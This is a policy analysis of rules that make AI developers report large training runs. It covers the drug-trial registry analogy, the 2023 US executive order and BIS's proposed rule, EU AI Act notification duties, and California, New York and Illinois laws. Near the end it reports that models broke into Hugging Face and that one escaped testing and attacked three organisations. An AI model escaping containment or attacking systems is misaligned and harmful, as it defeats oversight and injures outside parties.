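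Public access helps even when a regulator does little. Anyone can download the registry, so DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results and set up a website naming the sponsors responsible. But after years of such publicity, at least a fifth of results were still missing. Nobody knows how much fines would improve reporting, because the FDA has never imposed any. The same four elements can be used to judge the AI laws described in later sections.

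### How far the comparison with AI goes

Drug trials and large AI training runs are most alike at the start. Drug sponsors and AI developers both commit large sums to a plan before they know the result, and both gain from publicising successes. AI developers often forecast results before a large run, and could file these forecasts as targets with little extra work. Without a forecast on file, a developer can test a model on dozens of benchmarks and announce only the best scores, much as a medical researcher can emphasise whichever outcome improved.

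A trial, however, follows a written protocol and has a recognisable end. The US deadline for reporting results runs from the last participant's final visit for the primary outcome. A training run has no equivalent event. Engineers may change the data or settings midway, return to an earlier checkpoint, or extend the run because the model is still improving. A forecast made on the first day may therefore describe a model the developer is no longer building. A register could let developers amend the forecast, provided it kept the original and the date of each change.

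The lack of a clear end also makes it easy to postpone a closing report. Researchers have left finished trials marked "ongoing", and an AI developer could describe an abandoned run as paused. When OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning runs in August 2026, outsiders could not tell whether it would resume them all. Fixed deadlines would help, such as a report on the state of the run every six months after the start notice.

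There are also too few large training runs to compare groups of them, as Turner and colleagues did with drugs. If developers made ten large runs in a year and failed to report three, about the share missing in the FDA's estimate, those three could include every failure that year. But a regulator could track a handful of developers far more easily than the FDA can track thousands of sponsors, and in medicine the sponsors with the most trials comply best.

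Trade secrets are a harder problem, because drug companies can usually patent a product before they publish trial results, while AI developers rely more on secrecy to protect their training methods. Medicine makes some allowance for confidentiality. DeVito and colleagues set aside 666 trials that had official permission to report late, and the registry withholds one field as commercially confidential, which records whether a trial is part of certain applications to the FDA. AI law could allow similar delays, or require only the outcome of a run and not the technical details. But rivals could still learn something just from knowing that a run had failed.

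AI developers also need less outside approval. The journal editors' rule worked because researchers wanted to publish in those journals, whereas an AI company can announce a model on its own website. To sell a drug, companies had to show the FDA their failed trials as well as their successful ones, and researchers later used those files to measure what the journals had left out. Unless an AI regulator has a comparable source of information, it may be unable to tell whether its register is complete.

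## What did the 2023 US executive order require, and what became of it?

From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required AI developers to report current and planned large training runs. The Commerce Department carried out one compulsory survey under the order and proposed a permanent system of quarterly notices, but President Donald Trump revoked the order before that system began. The federal government therefore has little experience with start notices, but the proposed rule is a detailed example of how a government might collect them.

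### What section 4.2 required

President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups.

The first group was companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as models that are trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and work in many contexts. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons or evading human control.

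Since nobody can test a model that is only planned, the order covered "potential" dual-use models and used training compute to decide which ones. The companies had to give the government three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis":

- **Training:** any current or planned activities to train, develop or produce such models, and how the company protected the training process from attack.
- **Model weights:** who owned and possessed the weights (the trained model's parameters), and how the company protected them.
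- **Safety tests:** the results of red-team testing, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

The first item could require a company to report before it had trained anything, while the third applied only to a "developed" model. Until the government had written guidance on red-teaming, companies had to include the results of any tests they had done for certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to self-replicate. The order did not require companies to forecast how well the model would perform, so officials would have had no target to compare the results with.

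The order required Commerce to decide which models and computing clusters were large enough to report. Until then, the threshold for models was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies had to report their plans, but the interim threshold applied to any model that "was trained" with more operations than that, so a developer might have argued that it had nothing to report until its run had passed the threshold. Commerce read the wording more broadly and surveyed companies that were only planning such models.

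The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power, which would also give officials something to check developers' reports against. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre with fast connections between the machines. That is about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. A developer with half as many chips could do the same run in two months and would have to report the run but not the cluster.

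Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose a rule making American cloud companies report any foreign customer that rented their computers to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The companies would have to name the customer and disclose that the training run existed. Biden based this requirement on emergency economic powers and the rest of the reporting on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which became the main subject of dispute.

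### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also controls sensitive exports, issued a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan at an event held by Stanford University's Hoover Institution. According to *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a summary published the same day by the law firm Akin Gump, companies would have to tell the government about models trained with a large amount of computing power and provide information on safety testing. Raimondo said they would have to do this every time they trained a new large language model.

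The survey seems to have been more limited. BIS sent it to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models, so a company officials didn't know about would not have received it. The survey also seems to have recorded the companies' plans only once. The rule BIS proposed in September would have asked the companies for any changes since the survey, which would have been unnecessary if they had been reporting new runs all along.

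The public learned about the survey in stages. The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to require reports. Mayer Brown (2024), another law firm, connected that announcement to the survey only after BIS mentioned the survey in the proposed rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not published the replies or the number of companies that received the survey. Its press release on the rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called the survey a "pilot" and gave no results. The Defense Production Act restricts the publication of such replies, so the lack of published results is not evidence that companies failed to answer.

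The best available clue to whether any company reported a run above the threshold is an estimate in the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). Almost eight months after sending the survey, BIS put the number of companies above the thresholds for models and clusters at "between zero and 15". It added that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing Epoch AI's public database rather than its own survey. BIS may have chosen a wide range to protect the companies' confidentiality, or it may not have known the number. Either way, an outsider could not tell from these statements whether any company had reported such a run.

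### How the quarterly notices would have worked

BIS published its proposed rule on 11 September 2024. Under the survey, officials had to find the companies, whereas the rule would have made companies come forward themselves. The procedure had four steps:

1. By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The same applied to acquiring a large cluster.
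2. BIS would send the company questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to send a corrected version. It would have seven days to answer any questions that BIS asked to clarify its replies, and could ask for more time.
4. After a quarter with something to report, a company with no further activity would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. It could then stop writing until it had a new run or cluster to report.

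Suppose a company decided in March to begin a large run in August. It would have to notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would be due by 31 May, two months before the run began. The company would report the run again in July, because notices were due every three months and covered the next six. A run planned well ahead would normally appear in two notices before it started.

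The seven confirmations are unusual, and they would have made a company's silence easier to interpret. In Dye's model of disclosure, a company with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Under the BIS rule, for almost two years after reporting a run, a company would have had to either report another or state that it had none. A company that had never sent a notice would not have had to send confirmations, so BIS could not have told whether it had no large runs or was breaking the rule.

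The questions had to cover the order's three kinds of information and anything else relevant to the models' safety and reliability or to national security. BIS could have added questions about how earlier runs had ended. But the rule did not require a report at the end of a run, so whether officials learned the outcome would have depended largely on what they asked.

BIS also changed several of the order's definitions:

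| | Executive order (interim) | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run using more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations a second, connections above 100 gigabits a second, one data centre | More than 10^20 operations a second, connections above 300 gigabits a second, no limit to one data centre |
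| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Quarterly, covering plans for the next six months |

The new trigger was any AI training run above 10^26 operations. This was clearer because a company could apply it without first deciding whether its model might be dangerous. The rule also covered the foreign branches of American companies, so a company could not avoid it by having one of them do the training.

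BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". The definition explicitly included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so it would have covered the very large reinforcement learning runs developers have carried out since.

BIS did not explain whether a company should add together the operations used in different stages of training. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the order's threshold of 10^26. But if each stage is a separate "process", neither exceeds the threshold and the developer has nothing to report under the rule. BIS probably did not intend this, but a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could have made the argument.

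The rule might also have missed short runs. In its introduction, BIS described reports on activities during the past quarter as well as plans for the next six months. The legal text covered only runs that a company was carrying out or planning. If a company decided on a run in late April, began it in May and stopped it in June, the introduction implies that it should report the run in July, but the legal text arguably does not. A large cluster could have completed such a run in that time. BIS could have fixed this by adding a few words to the final version.

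### What commenters objected to

BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024. It asked in particular how often companies should report, whether the thresholds were right, and how it should store the information, which it called "extremely sensitive".

Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticised the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. This common objection is weaker if the aim is only to count training runs.

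The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which campaigns for limited government, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that the requirements would burden developers and threaten confidential business information, and that they could hold back innovation. It also accused BIS of abusing the Defense Production Act.

The complaint about the burden is not very convincing. BIS estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one employee's time. Even several times that much work would cost little compared with the tens of millions of dollars spent on a training run of this size.

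The concern about confidentiality is more serious. A company would have had to disclose its plans up to six months ahead, along with details of how it protected its models, and a leak could have helped competitors and hackers. BIS promised to treat everything as confidential, but that would also have kept the start notices from the public.

### Did the Defense Production Act allow it?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the government could secure the goods it needed for defence. Title I of the Act lets the president make companies give priority to defence contracts, and Title III provides loans and other support for production. Biden relied on Title VII, which includes a power to gather information, as Lawfare, a legal analysis site, explained in 2026.

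Under this power, the president may require reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. It expressly covers information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The BIS proposal set out the government's reasoning in the Federal Register:

- Makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and more powerful models could improve their products.
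- The government therefore needed to know how many companies were developing such models or could do so, in case it had to encourage production.
- The armed forces could not depend on models that were unreliable or easy to attack, so officials also needed information on testing and security.
- Foreign adversaries or terrorists might use similar models, and the defence industry had to prepare for that.

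BIS accordingly presented the reports as an "ongoing assessment" of an industry and put the rule among its existing regulations on defence industry surveys. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) likewise called the reporting an industrial base assessment.

Republicans in Congress had objected to the order from the start. In Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers warned that it would lead to a system in which developers needed permission. Saif Khan, an adviser at the Commerce Department, replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise". The text supports Khan on this point, since neither section 4.2 nor the proposed rule required a company to wait for approval before starting a training run.

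A second objection was that Congress had never given the president this power over AI companies. At a House hearing in March 2024, reported by The Washington Times (2024), the policy analyst Neil Chilson argued that the order would let the government watch a whole industry for risks that had nothing to do with production. Democrats on the committee offered a defence that was more political than legal, praising Biden for acting when Congress had not.

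Representative Jay Obernolte put the objection to Raimondo that June. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), he said that the Act was meant for securing munitions in wartime and that the companies concerned had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo answered that defence now depended on technology such as AI, semiconductors and drones. The foundation thought this missed the point, because AI was not in short supply and the reports would not increase production.

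The most detailed case against the order is Mehra's *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Mehra acknowledged that the Defense Production Act's information-gathering clause is broad and gives the president considerable discretion, but argued that the information must help to carry out the Act, whose purpose is to ensure the supply of goods and services critical to defence. Past presidents had used the Act for things like weapons, energy and pandemic supplies, whereas Biden's order cited discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Mehra thought the reports were really meant to prepare for future regulation.

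Mehra also suggested that a court might apply the "major questions" doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress has let an agency make a decision of great economic or political importance unless Congress clearly said so. But Mehra had no figures for the cost of compliance, and the BIS estimate of 5,000 hours a year would make it hard to show that the reports were a great economic burden.

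The best reply to Mehra is that the quoted passages about discrimination, displaced workers and labelling AI content all come from the order's opening sections, which set out its broad social aims, and not from section 4.2. The stated purpose of section 4.2 is to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. The proposed rule later explained the connection to defence in much more detail. Mehra also accepted that a president could probably require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign threats. On that view, the Act can support some compulsory reporting by AI developers, and the dispute is about how closely the information must relate to defence.

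Other legal analysts were also open to using the Act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* listed it among the most promising powers the government already had, but said that a strong system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need new legislation. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act one of the most important potential tools for governing AI, but argued that Congress should update it.

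The government had a stronger case for a single survey of the industry than for permanent reporting. A study of industrial capacity normally ends, but the quarterly notices would have continued for as long as companies trained large models. Another Lawfare article argues that governing frontier AI through Title VII goes against the marginal role Congress intended for it. A court might have agreed, although the clause BIS quoted does not limit the president to one report from each company.

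No court ruled on whether the Defense Production Act authorized the order's reporting requirements. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that nobody challenged the order before Trump revoked it, and concludes that the risk of litigation makes the Act too uncertain a basis for AI regulation. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued in January 2024, but only for records about why the administration had invoked the Act, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024).

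The Act is also temporary, so Congress has to keep renewing it. Congress let it lapse in 1990, and it was not in force during the Gulf War. When Lawfare discussed the Act in 2026, the latest extension ran only through September of that year. A separate statute requiring reporting would avoid both the need for renewal and the argument over what counts as defence.

### After the revocation

Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal the order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The quarterly notices had never begun, so companies had by then answered at most the survey from a year earlier.

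BIS does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), but the entry uses a copy of the text from November 2024. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* is better evidence. It lists the regulatory actions that agencies completed in the fiscal year to September 2025, and Commerce's entries include another BIS rule, on firearms licences, but not the one on AI reporting. The list doesn't record a formal withdrawal either, so the proposal seems to have lapsed.

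The revocation ended the instruction for Commerce to collect the reports, but it did not change the Defense Production Act. A 2012 order had already given BIS its power to gather information, and the proposed rule cited both that order and Biden's. While the Act remained in force, a later administration could in principle have sent another survey without waiting for Congress, although it would have faced the same legal objections. No second survey of training runs is publicly known.

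*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes from the episode that governments can administer reporting based on compute, although nobody has tested how accurate and complete the reports would be. That seems too generous. One confidential survey of companies chosen by the government shows that officials can send out questions, but not that developers would report unprompted every quarter, that they would include runs they later regretted, or that BIS would notice if a report were missing.

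By August 2026, the Trump administration was taking a voluntary approach to disclosure under its own executive order. In *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), Protect Democracy asked BIS for the full text of a voluntary framework for disclosure and pre-release review. An official had described the framework as complete by 1 August.

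## What must a developer tell the European Commission, and when?

The European Union's AI Act can require a start notice. Since 2 August 2025, a developer has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will take more than 10^25 operations to train, and it may learn this before training begins. The Act's definitions exclude some models that have not reached the market, so it is unclear whether a developer must report a run that never leads to a product. The Act does not require a closing report in either case.

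### Which models the duty covers

The Act's rules on models cover general-purpose models, which can competently perform many different tasks. Article 51 classes the most advanced of these as models "with systemic risk", and their developers have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be this capable if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can adjust this threshold without a new law.

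Unlike the rule proposed under the 2023 US executive order, the EU duty leaves out narrow models. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says a model that can only play chess or forecast the weather is not general-purpose, even if training it took as much computation as training many general-purpose models.

The duty is to report a model, not each training run, and the Commission defines a model broadly. It treats everything a developer does after the large pre-training run, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as development of the same model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, first suggested a stricter approach. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* would normally have treated a developer's own further training as creating a new model if it took more than about 3 × 10^24 operations. The final guidelines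 apply a similar test only when another company does the further training. If that company uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, it becomes responsible for the modified model and must notify the Commission if the original was a systemic-risk model.

A developer could therefore begin a very large reinforcement learning run on a model it had already notified, then abandon the run, without having to notify the Commission again. If SemiAnalysis was right that OpenAI built its models up to the GPT-5 series on a base model from 2024, the Commission might count them all as one model. In that case, OpenAI might also have until 2 August 2027 to comply, which is the deadline for models that reached the market before 2 August 2025.

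### When the two weeks begin

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the two weeks run from when the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second possibility can make the notification a start notice. Recital 112, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act, gives the legislators' reasoning. Training takes considerable planning, and developers reserve computing resources in advance, so they can know before training is complete that a model will pass the threshold.

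The European Commission says developers should estimate the total training compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission within two weeks.

Suppose a company decides on 1 March to start a training run on 1 May. If it estimates the training compute that day, the notice is due by 15 March. If it waits until 30 April to make the estimate, it can argue that the notice is not due until 14 May. By then, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could have used more than four times the threshold. The guidelines set no earlier date for the estimate, but a company that had reserved the chips in March would struggle to show that it did not yet know how large the run would be.

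A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must track its actual and expected computation, and notify the Commission if the total passes 10^25 or looks likely to. The total is cumulative, so pre-training and later reinforcement learning count together. Under the proposed US rule, a developer might have argued that they were separate runs.

### What the notice contains

The notice can be very short. The European Commission asks in particular for the estimated training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. It does not ask every developer for the run's start date, its expected end date or the performance the developer hopes to achieve.

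Developers may estimate the computation from their hardware or from the model's design, using the methods described earlier, and should document their assumptions. If they generate 100 pieces of private training data and keep the best ten, they count the computation used to generate all 100. They can leave out the computation used to test the model for dangers and to train separate "reward models" that score its answers during reinforcement learning.

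Developers can also leave out the training of a larger model that they use to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A developer could train a very large model, keep it inside the company, and sell only a smaller model that learned from it. The smaller model might fall below the threshold, and the Commission would then hear of the large run only if the developer had to report the large model separately.

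A notice will contain much more if the developer argues that its model does not present systemic risks even though its training compute is above the threshold. The developer should support this argument with the model's actual or expected results, including forecast benchmark scores. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's size, training data and training techniques. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a model safe enough to be an exception, and the developer's duties continue while officials consider the case.

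These forecasts are the closest thing in the EU procedure to a target fixed in advance, like the primary outcome of a clinical trial. But they will come from an unusual group of developers, because a company that expects its model to lead the field has no basis for an exception and so need not file a forecast. A company that wants an exception has an incentive to predict modest results. If the Commission grants the exception, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. This rule should reveal a model that turns out much stronger than forecast, but not one that disappoints, because a weak result would only support the decision.

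### Must a developer report a model it never sells?

Article 52 places the duty on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and the definitions of both terms refer to the market. The annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

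On a literal reading, a developer does not have to notify the Commission unless it releases the model. A company that abandons a run has placed nothing on the market, so it is not the provider of that model. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development activity before release, and an abandoned model never left development. Recital 97, which the AI Office quoted in its consultation, preserves the duty to comply "when, following such activities, a model is placed on the market", which suggests that the duties begin at that point.

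This reading gives the words "it becomes known that it will be met" almost no effect, because developers have normally finished most of a model's training by the time they release it. If they owed no notice until release, the legislators would have had little reason to discuss, in recital 112, what developers know before training is complete. EU courts usually avoid an interpretation that deprives part of a law of its effect.

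Recital 97 also offers some support for an early duty, because it describes the excluded models as those used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A company that trains a model to sell it has a commercial purpose from the start. On this view, the exclusion is meant for prototypes and laboratory experiments, not for models being developed for sale.

The European Commission takes the second view, at least for models that a developer intends to put on the market. It counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run. It expected the first notices by 16 August 2025, two weeks after the duty began to apply, from companies that had trained, were training or were planning to train a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market" after 2 August.

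The quoted phrase makes the developer's intention important. The two readings give different answers in several situations:

| What the developer does | Duty begins only with release | Duty begins when the developer plans a model for the EU market |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model for the EU market and releases it | Must notify, but not before release | Must notify before or during training |
| Trains a model for the EU market and abandons the run | No notice | Must notify if it knew the model would pass the threshold |
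| Finishes a model for the EU market and shelves it | No notice | Must notify |
| Trains a model purely for research | No notice | Probably no notice |
| Trains a model only for customers outside the EU | No notice | No notice |

The readings differ mainly on abandoned runs and shelved models, which selective disclosure hides. The second reading seems stronger, because it gives recital 112 a purpose and fits the commercial reality of large runs. But the plain wording of two definitions counts against it, and a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines do not bind developers and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Until the court does so, a cautious company with customers in Europe would notify the Commission, because the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

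Even if the court agreed with the Commission, a test of intention would be hard to enforce. A company can wait for the results before deciding whether to sell a model, and it could describe an uncertain project as research. Officials would need internal plans or budgets to show otherwise. A company could also say that it intended to sell the model only outside the EU. That is plausible for some developers, although the largest American companies would give up a great deal by keeping their best models out of Europe.

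The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that runs part of a company's customer service might count as placed on the market. It is less clear whether a model counts if it only helps the company's own researchers or is used to train a smaller model. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a court might doubt that a company can supply a model to itself.

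Legislators did not settle these questions when they amended the AI Act in 2026 through an "omnibus" law meant to simplify it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) leaves Articles 51 and 52, the definition of a general-purpose model and the exclusion in Article 2(8) unchanged. It mainly postpones and adjusts rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in regulated products.

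### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can show that they meet their other duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with a chapter on safety and security. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers that follow this chapter send the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework and Model Reports. The framework describes how the developer manages serious risks across its models. Each Model Report covers one model, and the developer prepares it before placing that model on the market.

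A Model Report can contain far more information for officials about a finished model than a notice with one number. But it can't replace a closing report, because the company prepares it for a release. The Commission's list of documents that developers submit also includes notifications, requests to reconsider a model's classification and reports of serious incidents, but nothing specifically for a model that a developer has dropped.

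Officials might still learn of an abandoned model by talking with its developer. The European Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" during training and expects developers of systemic-risk models to report proactively. It warns that companies outside the Code may face more requests for information, because officials will know less about how they work. This gives developers a reason to stay in touch, but informal conversations do not create a record of every run, and the developer largely controls what it mentions.

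The omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. The legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and do not need formal approval. Officials are therefore unlikely to get a closing report from every developer by adding that commitment to the Code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

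For the first year, the Commission could not punish a developer that ignored the duty to notify. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer fails to report a systemic-risk model, the Commission can itself classify the model as one and fine the developer for not reporting it.

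The Commission has to know about the model first. Its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes one possible source of this information, a secure tool that people working with AI developers can use to report violations. The tool could matter a great deal for abandoned runs, since employees may be the only people who know of them. The press release does not give the number of notifications or indicate whether any concerned a model still in training. Notifications are confidential, although the Act also provides for a public list of systemic-risk models.

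The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how officials can investigate. They may demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, including every level of access that the developer's own staff have. They can use their powers before opening formal proceedings, and in urgent cases can temporarily keep a model off the market. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting when the violation ends if it is a continuing one, so a developer that concealed a run could be fined long afterwards. But these powers also apply to "providers", so a developer asked about an unreleased model might argue that the Act does not cover it.

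A current dispute may test that argument. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the incident that led it to pause some training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 9 October the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss models escaping control, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

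Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported five days later that the EU was investigating both companies. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not mention unreported training runs.

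Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The legal dispute is about the same exemption that makes the duty to notify uncertain. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the boundary between laboratory work and such testing is often blurred. A test that was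 supposed to stay inside a closed environment but did not is especially hard to classify.

If a court held that a developer's duties extend to internal research, it would be much harder to argue that the developer need not give notice of a large run until it releases the model. A ruling for the companies could encourage developers to keep quiet about unreleased models. The court might also avoid the question, for example if it found that the models involved were versions of ones already on the market.

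## What do US state laws and federal proposals require now?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the largest AI models, but none requires a developer to report that it has begun a training run. Beginning a run above 10^26 operations can make a company a "frontier developer", but most of a frontier developer's duties apply only once it releases a model, uses one internally or has a serious safety incident. The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, follows the same pattern and would restrict what states can add.

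### Who counts as a frontier developer

California's law, SB 53, came first, and the other two borrow much of its wording. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass that threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its work into smaller runs, as it might have tried to do under the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024.

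New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition in its amended form, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Under both laws, a company that plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer on the first day of the run.

Illinois's law, SB 315, is less clear on this point. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers anyone who trains or "initiates the training of" a frontier model, but leaves out the words about intention. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could argue that it becomes a frontier developer in Illinois only once its training run passes that number.

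Suppose a company starts a training run planned for 3 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100 chips, then stops it after 20 days, at about 7 × 10^25. In California and New York, the company is a frontier developer, but it has no frontier model because the unfinished one never reached the threshold. In Illinois, it may not even be a frontier developer. The duties on release, internal use and incidents all concern frontier models, so on a literal reading none of them applies to this run.

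Starting another large run has no legal effect for the companies that carry out most of them. These companies are already frontier developers because they have trained a model above the threshold, so another run doesn't change their status or require them to file a new form.

Most of the duties also apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could spend far more than that on training and still have to do little more than report serious incidents and publish a short report if it released a model.

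### What a developer owes before release

Under all three laws, a large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. These are, roughly, risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased models and the risks of using them internally, so it applies while a model is still in development. But one framework can cover all of a company's models, and the company only has to review it once a year and publish any material change, so it can start or stop a training run without changing the framework.

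New York and Illinois also register AI companies, but not individual training runs. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if those details change or it transfers ownership of the model. Illinois requires the same information every year. Each state can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file.

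This register could serve as a start notice only once per company. If a large company had never trained a frontier model, its first statement would suggest that a run was under way or close. The register would reveal a new competitor, but it would not show how many runs established developers had made.

New York might be able to require more without passing another law. The state's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. The department can decide what else the disclosure statement must contain, and the Act lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to report the date and planned training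 compute of each large run would fit that wording reasonably well. Developers could object that the legislature listed what the statement must identify and included only facts about the company.

The laws' geographic reach may be a bigger obstacle. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else. That reasoning works for released models, but a company could train a model in a Texas data centre and abandon it before anyone in New York used it. New York could then claim authority only if some of the development took place there.

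### What a developer owes at release

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Release means making the model available to someone outside the company, unless the main purpose is for outside experts to test it.

Every frontier developer must state the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

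The report does not have to disclose the training compute, the date training began, the performance the developer had predicted or earlier attempts that failed. A developer could release a model that missed its target and comply fully without revealing that it had set one.

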